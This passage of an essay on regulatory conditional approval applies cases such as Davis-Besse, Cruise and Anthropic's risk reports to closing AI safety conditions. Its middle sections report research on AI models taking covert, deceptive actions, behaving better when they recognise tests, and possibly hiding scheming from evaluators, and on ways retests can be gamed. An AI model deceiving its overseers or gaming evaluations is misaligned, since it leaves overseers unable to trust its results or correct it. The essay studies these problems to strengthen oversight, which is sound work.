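| 30 April | Explain how it uses personal data, including that of people who don't use ChatGPT. Name a valid legal basis for training. Let people object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or deleted. Ask Italian users to confirm their age. |
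| 15 May | Run a public information campaign agreed with the authority. |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for a system to verify users' ages. |
| 30 September | Put the age verification system into operation. |

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had published more information about its use of data, added a form for objecting to training, and asked returning Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. It let people ask it to delete false information about them because, it said, it could not correct the model's output at the time.

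The Garante welcomed these steps and noted that OpenAI still had to run the information campaign and introduce age verification. Asking users for their age was an interim mitigation, since a child can easily give a false answer, and the age verification system due in September was meant to be the permanent fix. The order combined refusal with conditional approval. OpenAI had to meet the simpler conditions before it could return, but got more time for the harder one.

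The first deadline worked because OpenAI had no Italian service until it complied. After 28 April the authority had less leverage, since it would have had to ban a product that people were using again or begin a long case for a fine. OpenAI could also tolerate a month without ChatGPT in one country. A regulator in a larger market would have had more influence, but a ban there would also have disappointed more users.

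The Garante took much longer to impose a fine, deciding in November 2024 that OpenAI must pay €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the authority found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. The authority also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach. The decision required another public awareness campaign, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*.

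OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome, which suspended the decision in March 2025 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026) and annulled it on 18 March 2026. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the judge decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

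Under EU data protection law, the regulator in the country of a company's main European base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI set up its European base in Ireland during the Italian investigation. The annulment leaves open whether the Garante was right about ChatGPT, but it shows that an inspector should establish who has authority over the applicant before relying on a penalty that may take years to impose. The ban produced changes in four weeks, while the fine was still in dispute almost three years after the investigation began.

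### Who can attach conditions to an AI system

The EU's AI Act contains two powers that resemble conditional approval. The first, in Article 46, applies to high-risk systems, such as certain AI used in medical care, policing or essential infrastructure. Developers must normally complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they put a system on the market. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a specific system to be used before then for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts for a limited period while the developer completes the assessment without undue delay.

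Under Article 46, the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The article therefore defers the formal assessment, not the repair of a known defect. It sets no maximum period. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before they ask for permission. If the authority then refuses, they must stop using it at once and discard the results.

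Article 93 covers general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, which developers can release without the European Commission's approval. But if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it does so, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer to take measures. The Commission can then make that offer legally binding.

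A binding commitment could include every part of a condition, from the finding to the evidence for closure, although the Act does not require this. If a developer ignores a required measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. These powers apply only from August 2026, and the Commission would normally use them after release, when customers already depend on the model.

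California relies more on what developers say they will do. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the invented example, a month's delay saved the company $2 million, so a single $1 million fine would not deter that delay even if the fine were certain.

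Illinois and California also adopted AI audit laws in 2026. An audit can uncover a defect or a broken promise, but on its own it does not determine whether a model may operate. It leads to a conditional approval only if somebody can restrict the model until the developer has dealt with the auditor's findings.

### Promises a company can rewrite

A developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 must follow it by law, but the developer writes the framework and can change it without the state's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects to miss a commitment may therefore be able to change the commitment first, as long as it publishes its reasons.

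Companies can also choose which promises go into the legal document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its separate Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A regulator may not be able to enforce a promise that a customer reads in the Preparedness Framework.

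Many of the promises are too vague to enforce. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. The assessment covered only the companies' documents, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, but an outsider would struggle to establish that a low-scoring company had missed a condition.

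The same review found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how a revision can change what happens when a safeguard is late. Under version 2, from October 2024, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide immediately, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Such measures might include blocking the model's answers on a dangerous subject or passing questions about it to a weaker model.

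If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic promised to replace the model with a less capable one until the proper safeguards were ready. If it could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would delete them. The clause included an interim mitigation, a permanent fix and a severe consequence, but it set no deadline. The company's own leaders judged the interim measures. They had to share their plan with the board and with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, but neither was an outside inspector.

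In Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt the policy around roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

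There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may not make anyone safer. Regular risk reports could also give outsiders more to examine than a pledge Anthropic never had to carry out. But under version 2, whether Anthropic had to pause depended on its own safeguards, while under version 3 it also depends on how far ahead its rivals are, even though a rival's progress doesn't make an unsafe model safer. If several companies adopt similar terms, each can cite the others as its reason to continue.

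A company can make its promise more credible by making it harder to withdraw. It can write the promise into a contract or offer it to the European Commission as a binding commitment. It can also agree that any open condition will remain subject to the framework in force on the day the inspector accepted that condition. Anthropic or OpenAI could then still revise its policy for future models, but could not use the revision to escape an approaching deadline.

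## Checking that the permanent fix works

A firm deadline can make an applicant deliver a fix on time, but the fix may not work. Closing the condition on the cargo ship with the thinned hull plate should therefore take five steps:

1. The owner reports that a yard has replaced the plate, and sends the yard's records.
2. The surveyor goes aboard and confirms that the new steel is in the right place.
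3. The surveyor measures the steel and examines the welds to find out whether the defect is gone.
4. The surveyor looks for new defects, since the heat of welding can distort or crack neighbouring plates.
5. The surveyor lifts the interim mitigation, such as a limit on cargo, and records the closure.

The owner's report only starts the process, because even an honest owner may be wrong about what the yard did. For example, The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's patches for the weaknesses they found in its monitoring. The patches may well work, but an inspector following the five steps would still treat the weaknesses as open.

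Confirming installation matters most when there are many copies of a product. The 737 MAX's faulty sensor alert worked on only a few aircraft. An inspector who read the drawings, or tried the alert on one of those aircraft, would have concluded that every crew had it.

The inspector has to test the fix without the interim mitigation. If the reinforcing plate is left over the new steel, it keeps water out even when the new welds leak. An AI developer's filter can hide a failed fix in the same way, by blocking dangerous requests that the retrained model would have answered. The evaluator should switch the filter off on a private copy of the model and leave it on for everyone else.

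If the surveyor lifted the cargo limit as soon as the owner reported the repair, the crew would be relying on an untested repair. If the limit stays until the repair passes its test, a failure means another visit to the yard but no extra danger. The owner still loses income while waiting for the surveyor, so an inspector who insists on testing first needs enough staff to do the checks promptly.

### A retrained model is a new model

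Retraining an AI model can change any part of its behaviour, whereas a surveyor checking one replaced plate on a ship usually doesn't need to inspect the other end. If the developer in the invented example trains its model to refuse dangerous requests in less common languages, the model may also start refusing harmless requests in those languages, or get worse at something unrelated. Test results from before the retraining describe the earlier checkpoint and may not hold for the new one.

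Repeating every test would be safest. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but an expert may need weeks to probe a model by hand, and users would have to wait for the fix. Developers therefore rely partly on what they know about earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the catastrophic risks from all the company's models. It treats the continuity between Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models as evidence against the kind of deception that would undermine its tests.

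This argument is reasonable for behaviour that the new training is unlikely to have affected. It is weakest for the behaviour the developer was trying to change and anything close to it. An evaluator could repeat all the automated tests, plus the expert tests in subjects related to the change. The other expert tests could wait unless an automated result changed unexpectedly.

### Passing the test without fixing the fault

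The quickest way to pass a retest is to train the model on the cases it failed. In the invented condition, the evaluator attached the requests that got past the model's refusals. If the developer trains on them, the model may learn to refuse those requests but still answer the same questions when they are worded differently.

The developer needs examples of failed requests, because otherwise its engineers can't tell what to fix. The evaluator can share half of the failed requests and keep the rest for the retest. It should also write new requests of a different kind, for example in a language that neither half contains, because the requests it kept will closely resemble the ones it shared.

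Retesting only the requests that a model failed can make a useless fix look effective, even if nobody has trained the model on the test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer at random one time in ten, and fails 100 of 1,000 requests. The developer makes a change that has no effect, and the evaluator reruns only the 100 failures. The model will fail about 10 of them, and the developer can claim to have removed 90 per cent of the problem. Rerunning all 1,000 requests would show that the change did nothing, because the model would again fail about 100.

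Repeated submissions can also let a faulty model pass by luck. If a faulty model has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the developer submits ten equally faulty checkpoints, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. The evaluator should count the submissions and require a checkpoint that passes after several others have failed to pass again on new requests.

### Training models not to deceive

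OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research tried to correct scheming, a fault that is especially hard to retest. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. As a measurable substitute, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

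They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception. The model must also report any breach, treat doubtful actions as breaches and, if it can't comply, refuse the task and alert people. OpenAI hoped that a model applying general principles would behave well in new situations, whereas one that had only learned what earns a penalty might just become more careful not to get caught.

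The retest consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. Different researchers built these independently of the training environments, with different methods and for different uses.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| o4-mini | 8.7 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The rates fell about thirtyfold in environments unlike those used in training, which is good evidence that the models had learned more than the answers to particular tests. Some rare but serious failures remained.

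The improvement was much smaller on a separate set of conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT. Training reduced deception in these conversations, where a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it had not, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI cautions that the two results are not directly comparable because the methods differ. The second result matters more for closure because it is closer to what users experience. A fix that leaves almost half of the failures in place would not normally be enough.

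### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller, but suggests that evaluation awareness may be part of the reason. The researchers could investigate this because o3 and o4-mini write out their reasoning before they act. The models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the reasoning, and less often when they added such thoughts.

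The anti-scheming training also made the models more aware of being tested, so some of the measured improvement may not carry over to real use. Ordinary training to improve a model's abilities also increased this awareness, so a developer can run into this problem without having trained its model against the test.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 15 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. The table shows what happens if retraining improves only its ability to recognise tests.

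| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model recognises | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Misbehaviour in tests | 12 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Misbehaviour in real use | 15 per cent | 15 per cent |

The test results improve by three quarters, and users are no safer.

Awareness of being tested probably does not fully explain the result for o3. For the rate to fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent without any real improvement, the retrained model would have had to recognise at least about 97 per cent of the tests. That seems high for so many different environments, so the training probably also reduced deception itself. But we can't separate the two effects using the overall rates, and the reduction in real use could be much less than thirtyfold.

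OpenAI also warned that training might teach a model to conceal its scheming better. A model that has stopped scheming and one that hides it well look the same from the outside. Reading the model's reasoning can help tell them apart, but only if the developer has not trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. OpenAI wrote that "the field is unprepared" for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning people can't read. It said it had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming.

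Developers still faced the problem in 2026. In February, Anthropic expected that more capable models might get better at subverting its tests, and that it would then need more robust methods. Later that year, Astra did not misbehave in OpenAI's traps, but evaluation awareness could be part of the reason.

Tests can still reveal deception, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual but has no obvious reason to behave worse. An evaluator can therefore be more confident in refusing closure after a failed test than in granting it after a passed one.

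### METR's two reviews of one report

In spring 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic was concerned that AI able to do nearly all such work could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power, or could cause great harm if it had dangerous goals of its own.

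Anthropic could no longer rule this out with automated tests, because Opus 4.6 had become too good at them. The model scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks. Anthropic would have concluded from a score below 0.6 that it could not match an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether improvements to the tools and software around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this was more likely than not.

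METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that five of them had initially given other answers. Anthropic followed up with the five and concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. But one never directly answered the question, so METR thought Anthropic should have reported fifteen answers below 50 per cent and one missing answer.

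On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one covering the report as it stood and the other covering it with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The second version drops two criticisms. The more serious one was about the missing answer. The other was that the report left out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to the model's software. With these corrections, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence.

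METR's main criticisms of the argument are the same in both versions, because rewording the report could not resolve them:

- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "under 50 per cent", so the same answer could mean 1 per cent or 49.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could bias the results towards lower risk. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic applied strong pressure.
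- The report did not argue for its assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields.
- AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Both versions conclude that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any risky field.

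Public use provides useful evidence, but too late to justify a release. METR had relied on it before, in its March review of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

It is unclear whether Anthropic published the revision that METR expected. METR (2026) published both versions in May, advised readers to use the original, and promised another review if Anthropic's changes affected its opinions. As of 26 May, the update log for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) listed no revised February report. This is weak evidence, since the log mainly records policy changes, and Anthropic could have revised the report later or without logging it.

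For the sabotage report, METR (2026) based its second version on a revised draft that Anthropic sent on 3 March. This was a better basis because METR could read the corrections before accepting them.

METR did not decide in either case whether Anthropic could offer the model. Opus 4.6 was already in public use, and METR's updated opinion depended on Anthropic changing a report. If Anthropic never made those changes, the updated review would describe a version of the report that did not exist, and the model would remain available.

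Anthropic later corrected the February report on another subject. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Tests of the filters, however good, could not have revealed this problem, because the filters were not running on those platforms.

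An outside review of the August report could have checked how Anthropic had responded to METR's remaining criticisms. Since April, Anthropic's policy had allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request such a review, but the commentator thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so.

### A closure test for AI

In the invented example, the condition already requires the evaluator to use requests that the developer has not seen. Some should be adapted from real conversations, with personal details removed, because a model is less likely to recognise these as tests. The evaluator should also read the model's reasoning, where available, for signs that it suspects a test. If the failures occur mainly where there are no such signs, the overall pass rate is too high an estimate of how well the fix works in real use.

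The number of requests needed depends on the failure rate the two sides agreed in the condition. If they agreed on at most 1 in 1,000 and the true rate were exactly that, a run of 3,000 requests without a failure would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so it would be fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. A run of 300 would be much weaker evidence, because a model that fails 1 time in 100 has the same 5 per cent chance of passing it. These figures assume that the requests are independent, whereas 3,000 variations on one request would mainly show that the model refuses that request.

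Someone outside the company should run the test and decide which answers are failures. Many answers will be borderline, such as a refusal that still includes a useful detail, and staff who want to release the model may judge them too kindly. Anthropic's treatment of the missing survey answer shows that this can happen without anyone intending to mislead. The evaluator should count a missing or unclear result as a failure until somebody resolves it.

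The evaluator must also test the version that people use. For this it needs a private copy with the same checkpoint, hidden instructions and tools as the public service, and with only the filter switched off. It can then send a large set of harmless questions to both. If the answers differ by more than the model's normal variation, the public service may be running a different version. The developer should also list every place where the model runs, including its own offices, contractors' platforms and other companies' products, and the evaluator should check that the retrained model has replaced the old one in each.

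If the model passes, the developer can lift the filter in stages, starting with a small share of users, while staff continue to review a sample of conversations. The filter should remain available because a later update may bring the fault back. After a change to the model's instructions or tools, the evaluator can test a few hundred new requests and repeat the full test if failures increase. The evaluator should always repeat the full test after the model is retrained. Testing only on a fixed timetable could leave some updates untested. Anthropic, for example, expects to publish a risk report only every three to six months, and a developer may update a model several times in between. If an updated model fails, the evaluator reopens the condition and the developer restores the filter the same day.

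## How an applicant shapes the evidence an inspector sees

An inspector who retests a repaired model still depends on the applicant for the copy of the model, the list of places where it runs, and the records of what happened there. Few applicants would forge any of these, but they can also mislead an inspector by choosing which true facts to present.

If the developer in the invented example wants the evaluator to close the condition, it has at least six choices to make about its evidence.

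| What the developer chooses | What it reports | What the evaluator doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The model passed all three tests in the report. | The developer ran five tests, and the model failed the other two. |
| Version | The checkpoint refused 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests. | Customers use a later checkpoint that has more tools. |
| Time window | The filter has worked without a break since 10 March. | It was switched off for the first nine days of March. |
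| Sample | The model failed on 50 of 10,000 requests, or 0.5 per cent. | Only 500 of the requests were in less common languages, and 40 of the failures were among them. |
| Staff | The head of safety will answer any question. | The engineer who saw the failures will not be at the meeting. |
| Wording | "We have no evidence that anyone got past the filter." | Nobody has looked for any. |

In the sample row, the model fails on 8 per cent of requests in less common languages, which is the weakness the condition was meant to correct. The average hides this because so many of the requests are in English. An evaluator would see it at once in results broken down by language, but would have to think to ask for them.

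Applicants often shape evidence without intending to deceive. They may send a manager to meet the inspector because the engineer is busy, or report only the tests that finished on time. The effect on the inspector is the same whatever the motive.

### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

In 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let a reactor in Ohio run for seven weeks past an inspection date, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

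The reactor, at the Davis-Besse plant, belonged to FirstEnergy. It heated water under high pressure in a steel vessel with a six-inch-thick lid called the vessel head. Metal tubes called nozzles passed through the head. The water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can quickly corrode carbon steel if it leaks out and stays wet.

In spring 2001, inspections at another plant found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack could let the pressure force a nozzle out of the head, and cooling water would then escape through the hole. In August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. A thorough inspection required shutting the reactor down.

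FirstEnergy asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling. It argued that the reactor met the NRC's requirements and would still meet them in March. NRC staff had reasons to doubt this, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September, the staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were using. They drafted an order to shut it down.

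At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the agency's commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered several measures, including these:

- It would lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to slow the cracking.
- It would assign an operator to start emergency cooling if there was an accident.
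- It would bring the shutdown forward to 16 February 2002 at the latest.

The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. The arrangement had interim mitigations and a firm deadline, like other conditional approvals. But FirstEnergy had deferred an inspection rather than a repair, so neither side knew which defect they had agreed to tolerate.

The mitigations were also weak. One NRC official called them "window dressing", because a slightly cooler reactor would hardly slow a crack's growth in seven weeks. The NRC staff thought a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the delay, they learned that FirstEnergy had always meant to give the task to someone with other duties.

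FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February. In March, its workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and found three cracked nozzles, as NRC staff had predicted. On 7 March they also found a pineapple-sized hole that nobody had predicted. Acid had eaten through the head's carbon steel to its stainless steel lining, which was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold the pressure. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

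If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but warned that this estimate was very uncertain.

### What FirstEnergy had told the regulator

The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Even so, the corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for at least four years. The inspectors saw several signs of it, but FirstEnergy had an explanation or a plan for each.

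Until 1998, the plant lost no more than about 0.06 gallons of cooling water a minute from unidentified leaks. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons. FirstEnergy traced much of the loss to a faulty valve and repaired it in 1999, and the NRC concluded that the repair had worked. But the valve did not explain the whole increase, because the plant still lost between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute after the repair. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon, so its staff did not press the matter. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

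Boric acid also clogged the coolers that clean and chill the air around the reactor. Workers seldom needed to clean them before 1998, but did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. FirstEnergy made this cleaning part of routine maintenance, which the NRC did not consider important enough for an extra inspection.

The most serious failure concerned the vessel head. During the refuelling shutdown in 2000, FirstEnergy photographed rust-coloured boric acid on it. An employee said he had shown the photographs to an NRC inspector, who did not remember them. The inspector told GAO that even if he had seen them, he would have expected the company to clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy's work orders and later reports indicated that it had done so, but its workers had not removed all the acid because the restart schedule limited their time.

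The other plant records had mostly left things out, but anyone who relied on this one would have believed something false. The NRC could have discovered this by sending someone to look at the head. Its inspectors said they did not have time to follow up every job during a shutdown, and the agency inspected FirstEnergy less because it regarded the company as a good performer. That reputation depended partly on performance figures FirstEnergy itself reported.

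FirstEnergy also limited what it could find out, and a company that can't see a defect can honestly say that it knows of no problem. For more than ten years, mainly because of the cost, it put off a modification that would have made the nozzles easier to inspect. Its workers had to examine and clean the head through 18 openings, each five inches by seven.

### The argument over the NRC's decision

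The NRC also used FirstEnergy's information to estimate the risk. Partly from that information, the agency estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water. It used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such a loss would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives about a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage per year. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC calculated a chance of roughly 1 in 200,000, though a proportional share of the annual figure would be closer to 1 in 140,000.

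Even the lower number, 1 in 200,000, was ten times the limit of 1 in 2 million that NRC guidance suggested for relaxing a plant's operating rules. It also left out corrosion of the head. GAO's consultants thought the NRC should have anticipated corrosion, since French plants had already found it. NRC officials replied that the period was short and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere. They also disputed that they had used the 1 in 200,000 figure, but GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support their claim.

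The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. That standard would have been almost impossible to meet at Davis-Besse, because nobody could prove that the nozzles were leaking until the reactor was shut down for inspection.

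The NRC's commissioners rejected most of these findings. Replying for them as chairman, Meserve (2003) argued in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that no significant safety concern ruled out running the reactor until February. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and he thought it unfair to judge them by corrosion they had not known about. But he accepted that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's measures.

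Meserve is right that the staff judged the cracks well. But an inspection is also meant to find problems that nobody has predicted, and an estimate based only on known problems will always make postponing an inspection look safe. The staff were also less unanimous than he describes. GAO found that some were worried about letting the plant run, though none told managers that a nozzle was likely to come out. GAO could neither confirm nor refute the charge about money, because the NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision.

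In its comments on GAO's draft report, NRC (2004) objected that the report was unbalanced. NRC said it has to rely heavily on plant owners for complete and accurate information, which the law requires them to provide. GAO answered that NRC should not rely too much on that legal duty.

Fines were a limited deterrent against breaching this duty. In 2004, the NRC could fine a plant's owner up to $120,000 a day for each violation. During a routine shutdown, Davis-Besse's owner spent about $550,000 a day on replacement electricity. A careless or dishonest owner could therefore save more by staying open than it would pay in fines for a single violation, even if it was certain to be caught.

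FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor until March 2004, and the closure cost it about $640 million, more than ten times the cost of a routine closure. As a condition of restarting, it had to commission annual independent assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years. The NRC later fined the company. FirstEnergy also paid a penalty to settle a criminal case, and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant open.

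### What Cruise showed officials

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise explained that the car had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact.

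The human driver had fled, and the taxi's cameras had recorded what happened. Officials depended mainly on Cruise to learn what the taxi had done. Much of what is known about the company's behaviour comes from an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators.

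By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day, the company briefed the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials. Its staff planned to play a 45-second recording from nine cameras, let it "speak for itself", and discuss the dragging if somebody asked.

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. Under the talking points for the meeting, she was to tell officials that Cruise had "not identified a fault" in the car's response. During the meeting, the recording kept freezing because of the presenter's poor internet connection. At least two participants recalled that he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it.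 Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the whole recording less than three hours later, and the agency learned about the dragging by watching it.

The DMV and Cruise disagree about whether Cruise played the full recording of the accident at their meeting. The DMV says the recording it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it heard about the dragging from another agency. Most of the Cruise staff who were there remembered playing the full recording, but one shared the DMV's recollection, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not settle the matter. Either way, Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging. That morning, a senior Cruise executive had emailed the DMV's director a summary of the accident that left out the dragging.

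Cruise sent different employees to different meetings with officials, and some of them did not know about the dragging. The employee who briefed the mayor's office said she first noticed the car moving again while she was showing the recording. Cruise's chief legal officer attended the DMV meeting and said he still did not know about the dragging when he left. Officials could have asked either of them about it directly and received an honest answer that did not reveal it.

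Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging prepared the first report, which was due within a day, and two of the company's lawyers were asked to approve it. In the second report, a week later, Cruise said it had nothing to update. It included the dragging in the third report, on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

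The company went further with journalists. It showed them a shorter recording that left out the dragging. Its press staff continued to say that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior colleagues had learned that this was false.

The omissions affected safety as well as Cruise's reputation. On 3 October, the company's engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they could fix how the cars detected people close by or underneath. Two senior executives decided that the accident was too rare to justify this. The DMV could have restricted the cars itself, but Cruise had not told it of any reason to. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks after the accident.

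### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It said Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" reflected a basic misunderstanding of what regulators need to know (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Some evidence suggests that Cruise did not plan to hide the dragging. It sent NHTSA the full recording the same day, and its staff said they discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, where the recording played properly.

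Other evidence suggests the opposite. After the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the recording had cut out before the car moved again and that the agency would probably have questions, but he did not suggest calling it to explain. Employees also reported second-hand that a colleague at the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had missed the dragging.

The firm worked for the companies it was investigating. It read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it interviewed no regulators, so it heard only the companies' side of the disputed DMV meeting. Its report nevertheless harshly criticizes them and provides most of the evidence against them.

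Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations, in addition to those by NHTSA and the Public Utilities Commission. Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. It paid a fine in that case and further penalties to NHTSA and the Public Utilities Commission. The admission concerned a written report, so it does not show what the staff intended in the meetings.

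### Why silence should count as bad news

The officials at the NHTSA meeting did not ask whether the car had moved again. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions people should assume the worst when somebody with an interest in the outcome leaves something out.

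Suppose a product's safety has a score between 0 and 1, and every score is equally likely. The applicant knows the score and can prove it. The inspector knows the applicant has proof but can't force the applicant to show it. The applicant wants the inspector's estimate to be as high as possible.

If the inspector gave silent applicants the average score of 0.5, every applicant with a score above 0.5 would show its proof. The rest would have scores below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Once the inspector lowers the score for silence to 0.25, applicants above 0.25 do better by disclosing, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. This repeats until only an applicant with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by disclosing. The inspector should therefore give a silent applicant 0, and an applicant that expects this will disclose.

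This argument holds even if no law compels disclosure, as long as the inspector is sceptical. But it fails if the applicant might have no evidence to show.

### When evidence may not exist

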